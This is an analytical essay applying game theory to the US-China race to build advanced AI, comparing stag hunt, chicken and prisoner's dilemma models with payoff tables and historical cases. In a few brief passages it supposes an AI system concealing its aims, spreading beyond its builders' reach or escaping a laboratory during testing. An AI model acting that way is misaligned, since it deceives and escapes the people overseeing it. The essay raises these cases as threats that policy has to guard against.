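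The success of talk also only partly supports the theory. Players wrote free-form messages instead of choosing between Hawk and Dove, so they may have reached agreement in a simpler way than the theory describes. Misplaced trust also cost little, since a normal player who held back against an armed partner earned only £1 or £1.50 less than by arming too.

Earlier experiments that Khan surveys had mixed results. Gary Charness found in 2000 that pairs coordinated well when one player sent a message before choosing an action, but failed to do so without messages. Clark and colleagues found in 2001 that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate whether or not they did so themselves, as in an arms race.

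The size of the possible loss also matters. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* compares three stag hunts. Changing the relative riskiness of the two actions, meaning how widely the payoffs of one vary compared with those of the other, sharply changed how often players chose the risk-dominant action. Increasing the reward for choosing the better reply had no effect when relative riskiness stayed the same. This is a further reason to doubt that large benefits will be enough to make states cooperate if holding back alone remains very risky.

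Outsiders may make coordination harder. Baliga and Sjöström later studied how a third party could manipulate a conflict. In one equilibrium, a provocative message pushes some players into aggression. A technology company or a party faction that talks up the rival's hostility could play this role in an AI rivalry. Khan tested the idea by adding a third participant who recommended an action. In some versions more players chose aggression, but no increase was statistically significant.

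## Chicken: when both racing is the worst result for each

In chicken, a state that is sure its rival will hold back does best to race, while in a stag hunt it does best to hold back too. Each state in chicken wants to win alone but would rather give way than join a race that could ruin both. If its rival races, a state therefore has a reason to stop, but in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma it would have a reason to race.

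States also want different things in a stag hunt and in chicken. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* describes states that are satisfied with the status quo but struggle to reach their goals because there is no world government. Their situation is close to a stag hunt. In chicken, neither state is satisfied, since each would break joint restraint if it expected the other to put up with it.

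The political scientist Glenn Snyder compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma in a 1971 article that Zagare (2018), in *The Deterrence Project*, calls seminal. Snyder and Paul Diesing later tested theories of international crises on sixteen cases, including the Bosnian crisis of 1908 and the alert during the 1973 Yom Kippur War. A government in such a crisis may not know which game it is playing. Reassurance can work on a rival that is content with the status quo, but a rival that would expand wherever it could do so without a war may treat it as an invitation to demand more.

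### Three equilibria

In the earlier chicken example, the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent when one state races and 19 per cent when both do, because the race itself causes most of the danger. With L at 100 and the other standard numbers unchanged, racing alone is worth 3, joint restraint 0, giving way −12 and a joint race −21.

If A races, B loses 9 more by racing too than by holding back. If B holds back, A gains 3 by racing. So A racing while B holds back is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse. Each state prefers the equilibrium in which it races, and nothing in the payoffs favours one over the other.

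There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the rival races with probability r, racing is worth 3(1 − r) − 21r and holding back is worth −12r. These are equal when r is 1/4. In general,

r = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

Each state then races a quarter of the time, and both race one time in sixteen.

| Shared loss (L) | Each state races | Both race | Chance of catastrophe | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
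| 60 | 63% | 40% | 8.6% | −7.1 |
| 100 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.9% | −3.0 |
| 200 | 3.7% | 0.14% | 0.2% | −0.5 |

When L is 200, r is 1/27 and both states race with probability 1/729. In this equilibrium, a worse possible catastrophe raises each state's average payoff because both become so much less likely to race.

In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed how such probabilities can arise even if no government chooses at random. A private factor, such as a laboratory's latest safety results or a leader's nerve, determines each government's choice. The rival can't see this factor, so it has to estimate the odds that the government will race. A small change in that estimate can reverse the rival's best choice. For example, A does best to race if it puts B's chance of racing at 20 per cent, but to hold back if it puts that chance at 30 per cent.

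### Giving way, taking turns and sharing

Giving way is rational in chicken, but it is still a bad result for the state that does it, and how bad depends on the terms. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the experience of the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about an AI race. Although committed to Western values, the facilitators have grown more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They regard losing on those terms as far better than a global catastrophe. But they have also often seen strong safety efforts fail late in the game, when states that were behind started a conflict to stop a rival's hegemony from becoming permanent.

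Drivers who meet repeatedly at a one-lane bridge can take turns. With L at 100, two states that took turns would average −4.5 each, worse than the −3 each gets in the mixed equilibrium, because one or the other would race every time. A state that let its rival go first might also never get its turn. Taking turns makes more sense for projects that bring a temporary advantage than for superintelligence.

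The states could instead let one careful project go ahead and divide what it produced. A lone project with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe gives each state an expected loss of 2 when L is 100, so both would prefer it to joint restraint if each expected more than 2 in benefits and neither expected to be dominated. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, dividing the prize equally removes all incentive to deploy AI first. But the state with the working system could later keep everything, which is the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

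### The advantage of looking committed

A pedestrian who steps in front of a truck can make it stop, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. The economist Thomas Schelling uses this example in *The Art of Commitment* to show that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the other side, as long as the other side believes it.

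A side can make its threat to press on believable by giving up its ability to retreat. Schelling recalls that the Greek commander Xenophon, facing an attack, placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine, so that only the enemy could withdraw. Borrowing a phrase from accident law, Schelling says the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other the "last clear chance" to turn aside. A government in an AI race could sign ten-year contracts for chips and electricity, pass a law against any pause, or leave the pace to companies that it can't easily stop. Its rival would then be the only one able to prevent a joint race.

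Seeming not quite in control can also help. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically, and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling thinks such displays can work but doubts a government that has to appear responsible can keep them up. He adds that even a responsible government can't guarantee its moderation in every circumstance.

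This lack of a guarantee can deter a rival. A flat promise to join any race the rival starts is hard to believe, because a state would lose 9 points by keeping it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) discusses an alternative, the "threat that leaves something to chance". When L is 100, racing is worth less to A than joint restraint if A believes there is more than a one-in-eight chance that B will join in. If A races anyway, B's expected loss from the gamble is about 1.1 points. When L is 200, a chance of 1 in 41 is enough. The uncertainty could come from companies that B's government only partly controls, or from a legislature whose reaction nobody can predict.

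If threats always worked, their size wouldn't matter, since nobody would carry one out. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that the possibility of error limits how large a threat should be, because a threat can fail or the threatened disaster can happen by accident. Judging by the numbers in their model of the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides seem to have come very close to the brink.

Commitment does not solve the problem if both states can use it. Each then wants to commit first, and both may have signed contracts and passed laws before noticing what the other has done. They would then be locked into the race that both most wanted to avoid.

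A commitment also has no effect on a rival that doesn't know about it. A state playing chicken therefore has a reason to advertise that it is racing, whereas a state that means to cheat on an agreement has a reason to hide it. Public announcements of AI spending fit chicken better than secret projects do, though governments and companies also make such announcements to impress voters and investors.

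### How a rival can exploit fear

With L at 100, a state does best to race once it is more than 75 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. Suppose A is 70 per cent sure, and then B's leaders say publicly that a joint race could end humanity. If this raises A's confidence to 80 per cent, A switches from restraint to racing. In a stag hunt, the same statement would give A more reason to hold back.

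Each government gains by seeming unafraid. It may play down the danger, praise rapid development and discourage its own scientists from publishing alarming results, even if it is worried in private. Each side then sees only the other's show of confidence and may conclude that it must give way to avoid disaster, although both would accept joint restraint if they could rely on it.

New evidence of danger is harder for one side to exploit if it persuades both. If both raise their estimate of L from 100 to 200, A has to be more than 96 per cent sure that B will hold back before racing is worthwhile. A warning that frightens only B makes racing more attractive to A, because A can then expect B to hold back.

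The state that gives way may be the stronger one. In what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway. Safety work slows development in their model, so the leader's caution gives the laggard a small chance of overtaking it, and the laggard races. Unlike in chicken between equals, only one of the lopsided outcomes is stable. That outcome is worrying because if the laggard wins, the winner will be the state that took fewer precautions.

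### Whether anyone would see the collision coming

Two states racing to build AI might not know when their last chance to prevent a loss of control had come. In Chicken, the drivers can see each other, and either can prevent the crash by turning the wheel at the last moment. In 1962 the American and Soviet governments could watch each other's ships and knew roughly what would count as war. But an AI system that concealed its aims could spread beyond its builders' reach before anyone saw a reason to stop. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* similarly argues that people will probably recognise only in hindsight the moment when AI became decisive for power.

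Reliable warnings would create another problem by making racing more attractive. Suppose some catastrophes would give enough warning for the states to stop them without further loss. With L at 100, once this is true of more than about 53 per cent of catastrophes, matching a racing rival becomes better than giving way. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and both states race. The remaining danger may be acceptable if the warnings are real, but governments that wrongly believe they can stop a catastrophe at the last moment will race as though the risk were half what it is.

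The analogy with drivers also fails after one side has swerved. One driver's swerve prevents the crash, but a state that leaves an AI race removes only part of the danger, and how much depends on what the winner does next. The figure of 2 per cent assumes that the winner slows down. If the winner doesn't trust its rival to stay out and keeps running a 10 per cent risk, racing alone is worth −5 when L is 100, and neither state wants to win. The game is therefore Chicken only if the winner will use its lead to be careful and the loser can show that it has stopped.

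### The suicide region

The harder objection is that leaders wouldn't swerve even if they saw the collision coming. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) argues that no company would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but that the calculation changes when the prize is the world. All states share the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize, so each state treats the risk as fixed and races, a situation called the "suicide region".

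*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives the argument a formal model. Let π be the probability that the AI stays under control, V the value of the prize and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the two states expect:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)L − I.
- Coming second: −(1 − π)L.

The loss from catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels out, so going first is better whenever V is above I/π. But the first state expects an actual gain only if V is above (I + (1 − π)L)/π. The suicide region lies between these two values. If π is 0.8, I is 1 and L is 100, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. If L is 1,000, the lower limit is unchanged but the upper limit rises to about 251, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which states deploy at an expected loss.

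In the same model, a state has an extra reason to deploy first if it thinks its AI is less likely to escape control than its rival's. If it thinks the difference is 5 percentage points, this "saviour premium" is worth 5 when L is 100. That exceeds the cost of the investment, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worthless. The paper infers that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not stop the race and might speed it up.

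The algebra is right, but it compares going first only with letting the rival go first, and leaves out joint restraint. The paper's defence is that it describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. Even then, the catastrophe cancels out of the comparison only if a second racer adds no danger. In the chicken example, joining a race adds 17 percentage points of risk. When L, the loss from catastrophe, is 100, this lowers a state's expected payoff by 17, while replacing domination with an arms race raises it by only 8. A warning shot that raised L to 200 for both states would make a joint race much less likely.

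Leaders who live by "better dead than red" would race without any such cancellation. With L at 100, matching a racing rival becomes better than giving way once the loss from being dominated rises from the standard 10 to more than 19. Chicken then turns back into a prisoner's dilemma, and a rival's commitment to race no longer frightens leaders into stopping. This happens even if they think defeat is only about a fifth as bad as ruin, because they are choosing between near-certain defeat and an added 17 per cent risk of ruin.

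Khrushchev gave way in 1962 by withdrawing his missiles from Cuba, despite his earlier talk of automatic rockets. But he obtained a private American assurance about missiles in Turkey, and the Soviet Union kept its independence and its nuclear deterrent. A leader who expected permanent subjugation by a rival's superintelligence would have much less reason to swerve.

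## What turns an AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt

A leader who would always race against a racing rival might still hold back if the rival did too. This requires the leader to value joint restraint (R) more than racing alone (T). That preference is the only difference between a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

With the standard numbers and L at 30, T is 2, R is 0, P is −7.7 and S is −13. The table shows how much each payoff has to change, with the other three fixed, to end the prisoner's dilemma.

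| Change | Payoff needed | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|
| Joint restraint becomes more valuable | R above 2 | Stag hunt |
| Racing alone becomes less valuable | T below 0 | Stag hunt |
| Holding back alone becomes less harmful | S above −7.7 | Chicken |
| Joint racing becomes more harmful | P below −13 | Chicken |

A worse catastrophe lowers the payoffs for racing alone (T), for both states racing (P), and for holding back while the other races (S), but it leads to a stag hunt only because it lowers T. If a lone racer ran no risk, T would stay at 5 no matter how bad the catastrophe was, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a game of chicken.

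In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, greater danger to the racer can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. For players who never vary their choice, the game is a deadlock if the maximum risk of a final setback is below about 13 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 51 per cent, and a stag hunt from there to about 92 per cent. A player who looked only one round ahead would see a deadlock at any level of risk.

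### Jervis's payoff variables

The *security dilemma* is the problem that the measures a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. Jervis's 1978 article on the subject lists what makes cooperation more likely despite this problem. He had in mind a stag hunt, or a prisoner's dilemma that the same states play repeatedly, where changing any of the four payoffs in favor of cooperation helps. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, it matters more which payoff changes.

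The gain from joint restraint, R, could include trade in chips, joint medical research, or a guarantee that both countries will share the benefits of AI systems developed slowly. Such benefits count only if the states would lose them by racing. If R rises from 0 to 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, but a state still needs to be 84 per cent sure of its rival's restraint. If R rises to 10, 40 per cent is enough.

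Jervis points out that even a benefit that goes only to the rival can help, because it makes the rival more likely to cooperate, unless the benefit also makes the rival more dangerous, as advanced chips might. He doubts that trade alone prevents war, since the United States was Japan's most important trading partner before they fought. Large shared benefits also give each side leverage, because it can threaten to end them. President de Gaulle of France won concessions from his partners in the Common Market, the forerunner of the European Union, by threatening to break it up.

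The gain from exploiting a restrained rival is part of T. This gain may be low because the state can't turn its military advantage into political gains. With AI, whether it can depends on how decisive a lead would be. The gain may also be low because the state doesn't want what it could take. And exploiting a rival can hurt the state later. After 1871 the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck wanted to preserve the status quo, but his earlier wars had left other governments unwilling to trust him.

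Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited (a low S) drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to let the Soviet Union lead for a while, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. A government considering a pause in AI development also has to judge whether it could safely let a rival lead for a while.

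However, raising S alone produces a game of chicken. A state that can safely fall behind has less need to match a racing rival, but it is still as tempted to race when its rival holds back. A stag hunt requires measures that also lower T. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes two guarantees that would raise S and lower T. States could guarantee that their AI programmes will not significantly change the balance of power among the major states. More modestly, they could guarantee that AI will not undermine another state's nuclear deterrent, even if the balance shifts. Either guarantee would limit both what the leader could win and what the follower could lose.

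A state may even want its rival to be harder to attack. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better. Jervis warns that states that are safe because they are stronger than everyone else can use that safety to exploit others. He thinks the best arrangement is for a state to lose little if others cheat but a great deal if cooperation breaks down.

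Greater harm from joint racing lowers P, but Jervis saw that this could create a new problem, because the game becomes chicken if joint racing is the worst result for both sides. Suppose a race between two states would bring a serious risk of war over Taiwan that a lone racer would not face, so that P falls from −7.7 to −20. A state then does best to hold back only if it is less than 78 per cent sure that its rival will hold back.

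### Expecting the other side to cooperate

The last of these variables is each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. This is a probability, not a payoff, so changing it can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, it determines whether each state is confident enough to cooperate.

Jervis recommends using inspections and dividing a large exchange into small ones. Each side can then check that the other has kept its word before going further, and loses little if the other has cheated. Two governments could agree to postpone one large training run at a time instead of promising a ten-year pause at the start. This would help less if a single secret run could produce a decisive lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when a state could break out and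 finish first.

A government that is sure of its own good intentions can easily misread its rival. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it was like the guilty man in the Bible who flees when nobody is chasing him. On this reasoning, Soviet objections proved that the Soviet Union was aggressive. An American government that considers its AI programme purely defensive could likewise take Chinese alarm as proof that China is aggressive.

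Officials can also leave joint restraint out of their calculations. Jervis cites a 1903 memorandum in which the British army considered what would happen if only Britain built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. The army concluded that Britain should build, without mentioning the possibility that neither would. People who argue that their country must build superintelligence because the rival will otherwise build it first also leave out the possibility that neither builds it.

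### Attack, defence and telling them apart

The *offence-defence balance* describes whether it is easier to attack or to defend. When attackers have the advantage, a state gains more by racing alone and loses more by holding back alone, so T rises and S falls. Better defences lower T and raise S. In the stag hunt with L at 70, a 10 per cent cut in both the gain from dominating and the loss from being dominated lowers the required confidence from 46 to 22 per cent.

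Jervis separates two questions about this balance. If a dollar spent on attack can overcome more than a dollar spent on defence, arms races are likely. If forces do better by striking first than by waiting, crises are likely to turn into wars. A new AI cyberweapon could make crises more dangerous without starting an arms race if it worked only as a surprise and defenders could cheaply block it afterwards.

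Governments act on what they believe about the balance between offence and defence, and they can be badly wrong. Before 1914 most European leaders expected a short war that would favour whichever side attacked first. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the armies had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory.

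The evidence on whether AI favours attack or defence is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding software vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders. In biosecurity, it cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on access to frontier AI and cybersecurity, stresses that the costs of attack and defence fall unevenly. Well-resourced defenders may gain from AI while weaker states fall further behind. If so, AI could make the United States and China safer from each other's cyberattacks while making smaller countries more vulnerable to attacks from either.

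Governments will also find it hard to know which of them is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore each believe they were ahead. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make them quick to attack in a crisis.

Jervis's other variable is whether outsiders can tell a defensive programme from an offensive one. If they can, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and peaceful states can recognise each other. A line of forts, for example, cannot be used to invade. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not hunt other submarines, so either superpower could add more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Adding land-based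 missiles could not reassure the other side in this way, because they were equally useful for retaliation and for a first strike on its missiles.

Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous | States alarm each other, but both may still be secure |
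| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | Aggression is possible, but preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

General-purpose AI belongs in the upper row for now. The same model can repair software or break into it, and the same data centre can train a system for either task, so a rival learns little about a government's intentions by counting its chips. Some protective measures are easier to recognise, such as offline backups of the software that runs a power grid, which can't be used to attack anybody. These measures raise S without making a state more threatening, and give its rival some reason to expect restraint.

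Distinguishing attack from defence does not help prevent loss of control, though. A powerful AI system that a government built only to defend its networks could still escape, and its defensive purpose would not lower q1 or q2.

### Five factors for AI companies

The same variables appeared in work on AI companies long before governments were discussing limits on superintelligence. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, asked how companies could avoid a race to the bottom on safety. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each matches one of Jervis's.

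| Factor | Meaning | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| High Trust | More confidence that others will cooperate | The probability of restraint |
| Shared Upside | More value in joint cooperation | Raises R |
| Low Exposure | Less harm from cooperating alone | Raises S |
| Low Advantage | Less gain from exploiting others | Lowers T |
| Shared Downside | More harm when nobody cooperates | Lowers P |

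Askell and colleagues expected close competition to make cooperation harder. They cited OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first as an example of a remedy. They also noted that repeating the game can make a prisoner's dilemma resemble a stag hunt. Neither remedy requires competitors to fear catastrophe more.

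The list identifies what makes cooperation more attractive, but not which game will result. Shared Downside alone can produce chicken, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that in such games, trusting the other side to cooperate makes defecting more attractive. The comparison between companies and states is also limited, because courts, regulators and customers can penalize a company for carelessness, but no court can do the same to a superpower.

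### When a pause becomes worthwhile

Roussel and colleagues combine several of these variables in one model. Each of two states either races or pauses, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1, but gets 0.3 if W is 0.7, perhaps because useful technologies spread. A catastrophe is worth −C to each state, so a C of 3 means it is three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

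The winner has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. The *capability gap* is the front-runner's lead, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. When σ is 0.1, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5, so a state that races against an equal but paused rival wins about 82 per cent of the time.

For equal states with W at 1, the expected payoffs are:

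- Both pause: 0.5.
- Racing alone: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or about 0.695 − 0.123C.
- Both race: 0.425 − 0.15C.
- Pausing alone: about 0.182 − 0.123C.

With unrounded figures, the payoff from racing alone falls below 0.5 once C reaches 1.59, and joint pausing becomes an equilibrium. Racing remains the better reply to a racing rival until C reaches 8.86, so the game is a stag hunt between these two values. If C is 3, for example, a state should pause if it is at least 48 per cent confident that its rival will. Above 8.86, joint pausing is the only equilibrium.

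Roussel and colleagues also use "worlds" for four combinations of stable outcomes. In *Preemption* both states race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. *Trust* is the stag hunt, and in *Subversion* the front-runner pauses while the laggard races. The first two rows below show the cases already described, where W is 1 and 0.7. The other two apply the same formulas to greater uncertainty and to a front-runner that would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice.

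| Case | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | None | Above 8.86 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | None | Above 5.91 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | None | Above 2.16 |
| Clear front-runner, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.35 | None | 1.35 to 3.56 | Above 3.56 |

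A smaller prize for the winner lowers how severe a catastrophe must be to make a joint pause stable, and how severe it must be to make a joint pause the only stable outcome. A clear lead can remove the need for trust. When C is 5, equal states pause only if they trust each other. If one state is clearly ahead, both pause anyway, because the leader would pause whatever its rival did, and the laggard knows this.

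The thresholds depend heavily on the assumed figure of 15 per cent. Roussel and colleagues defend it with surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Those surveys were about AI in general, so they don't show how much danger a race adds compared with a pause.

In the model, the number also sets both the danger of racing and the speed that a state gains by racing. The game is a stag hunt when C is between about 2.9 and 5.2 if the number is 5 per cent, and between about 0.6 and 21 if it is 30 per cent. A more reckless race thus makes a joint pause easier to sustain, but it also makes a state less willing to pause while its rival races, because the rival would be almost certain to win.

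Even when both states pause in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence and collects the prize, so a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each. A real moratorium would preserve the existing balance of power, which governments could value quite differently. In the standard numbers, the loss from being dominated is twice the gain from dominating, so the existing balance lies two-thirds of the way up the scale from being dominated to dominating. If a joint pause is worth 0.67 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing alone stops being worthwhile at a C of only 0.23. But a government that sees its position as poor and values the pause at 0.2 would want to race alone until C reached about 4.

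The meaning of σ is doubtful for the same reason. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, yet in their formulas one state always succeeds. A larger σ favours pausing because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A government that thought superintelligence might be impossible could reason differently, since it would expect both less reward and less danger from a race.

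Rendall and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes opinion polls, open letters from experts, and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up after a summit in 2023. But American policy has not kept moving in that direction. They quote the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

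### Racing ahead of safety research

States can switch between racing and pausing over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms can at any moment change how fast its AI's capability grows, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents how well researchers and institutions can handle powerful AI, rises at a fixed speed between zero and one.

The danger depends on the more capable firm, and there is none while that firm stays at or below the threshold. If the firm moves above it, both firms face a *hazard*, a chance per unit of time that a disaster will permanently end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh call it *pacing* when a firm advances at the same speed as the threshold.

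Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If u is the speed of safety progress, two comparisons decide what is stable:

- If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − u)(α − β).
- If the leader paces while its rival keeps racing, the leader gives up growth of (1 − u)α.

When the hazard is below the lower amount, both firms gain from a race, and permanent pacing from a tie is not an equilibrium. When it is above the higher amount, the leader prefers to slow down even if its rival won't, so only pacing is stable. Between the two amounts, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If the hazard increases with the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh substitute the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

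In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and u is one half, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing would be better for both firms. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 from racing, and this difference of less than 2 per cent is enough to keep the race going.

Faster safety progress makes restraint easier, because firms that can advance quickly without danger have less to gain by going faster still. If u rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the hazard above the threshold is constant, the boundaries fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Better safety research makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. If the hazard rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

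Patience also favours pacing if the hazard grows as the frontier moves further above the threshold, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of a race. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, patience makes no difference.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's new models only after a delay, so a firm can build a lead in secret and keep it even after its rival starts racing too. Their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing survives. With the same α, β and u, patience as in their example and a constant hazard, this maximum is about four times as long at a hazard of 0.8 as at 0.6, and about seven times as long at 0.9 as at 0.6. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing survives any delay. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as staff from the research organisation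 METR, could shorten the delay in seeing rivals' models.

In this version, an AI system is dangerous only after its developer deploys it. This is a serious gap for analyzing loss of control, since a system could escape from the laboratory during testing.

Two other features would matter for any agreement between states. A pacing leader must let its follower catch up, which an American government might refuse to do with China. Restraint can also come too late. Existing AI remains dangerous during a pause, so once the frontier is far enough above the threshold, the losses from waiting for safety research to catch up exceed the benefits, and both firms keep racing.

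The firms in the model also have less at stake than the United States and China would. A firm that falls behind keeps earning, and it can lose only future profits in a disaster. A state may fear domination far more than lost revenue, and extinction even more. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted the harm a disaster does to everyone else.

### Why the models disagree

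For two equal rivals, both models pass through the same three stages as the standard payoff table with independent risks. At first only racing is stable, then both racing and restraint are stable as the danger grows, and finally only restraint is. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues never reaches the last stage because it assumes that one-sided restraint doesn't reduce the danger.

In the others, one-sided restraint does some good. When the risks are independent, it removes one of the two projects that could fail. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first with a safe system. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down keeps the frontier at a safe level until its rival overtakes it.

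The middle stage exists only if a rival's racing gives a state more reason to race. Conitzer's model of self-improving AI never produces a stag hunt if the damage from two processes adds up. But he also considers a version in which a second process adds no damage, so a state that abstains while the other starts gives up its own benefit without reducing the damage. If that benefit is 1 and the damage is 1.5, this version is a stag hunt in which a state does better by abstaining only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to abstain. Conitzer thinks the damage added by a second process is probably somewhere between these two cases.

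Roussel and colleagues find that a larger winner's advantage makes a joint pause harder to sustain, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain the more a rival's progress hurts a firm. In their example, raising β, which measures this harm, from 1 to 1.5 lowers the hazard at which pacing becomes possible from 0.5 to 0.25. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A firm that breaks away soon ends up racing its rival, and a larger β makes that race less profitable. In Roussel and colleagues' model the choice is final, so a state that breaks away can win before its rival reacts.

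In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a lead makes the front-runner more cautious because it can pause and probably still win. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish line, a leader that slows down eventually loses its lead.

Which model better fits the United States and China therefore depends on whether the first superintelligence would end the contest. If it would, reducing the winner's prize would probably encourage restraint more than promises to respond to cheating. If the contest would continue and each side had time to react, how quickly they could detect each other's progress would matter more.

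## When states disagree about the danger

In the models so far, both states hold the same view of the danger. Real governments read different evidence and trust different experts, so one may see a prisoner's dilemma where the other sees a stag hunt. Each then acts on its own estimate, whatever the true danger is.

### Two estimates of one catastrophe

Suppose the standard numbers and independent risks of 10 per cent still apply, but State B thinks a catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by only 30. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma for B, so B races whatever A does. A's response depends on its own estimate of the loss.

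- If A puts the loss at 70, matching B is worth −15.3 and holding back −17. A races too, although it would have kept to joint restraint if B had.
- If A puts the loss at 120, matching B is worth −24.8 and holding back −22. A holds back and concedes the lead.

The next table gives the equilibria for each pair of estimates, provided that each state knows what the other believes.

| | B puts the loss at 30 | B puts it at 70 | B puts it at 120 |
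|---|---|---|---|
| **A puts the loss at 30** | Both race | Both race | A races alone |
| **A puts it at 70** | Both race | Both hold back, or both race | Both hold back |
| **A puts it at 120** | B races alone | Both hold back | Both hold back |

One very worried state is enough to solve the trust problem in a stag hunt. If A is so worried that it is certain to hold back, B has no reason to race if it estimates the loss at 70. But if B estimates the loss at 30, it will race and take the lead because A holds back.

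States usually have to guess each other's estimates of the loss. A state that puts the loss at 70 holds back only if it is at least 46 per cent confident that its rival will too, so it races if it thinks the rival is more than 54 per cent likely to be a sceptic. Two states that both put the loss at 70 may race because each mistakes the other for a sceptic.

A government can also doubt its own estimate. Suppose A thinks the loss is either 30 or 120. Its choice depends only on the probability-weighted average, and the tipping points are still 50 and about 89. A stops wanting to race alone once it thinks 120 has a 22 per cent chance of being right, but it holds back while B races only if it puts that chance at 65 per cent or more.

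### Sharing evidence and feigning fear

A worried state has a strong reason to share its evidence. If A estimates the loss at 120 and B estimates it at 30, A expects a payoff of −22. If B then gives A's figure a 25 per cent chance of being right, B's average estimate rises to 52.5, and B no longer wants to race if A holds back. A's payoff rises to 0, even though B still thinks A is probably wrong.

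Such a small change of mind is enough only because B can be sure that A will hold back. If A put the loss at 70, it might race, and B, with an estimate of 52.5, would need to be 93 per cent confident that A wouldn't.

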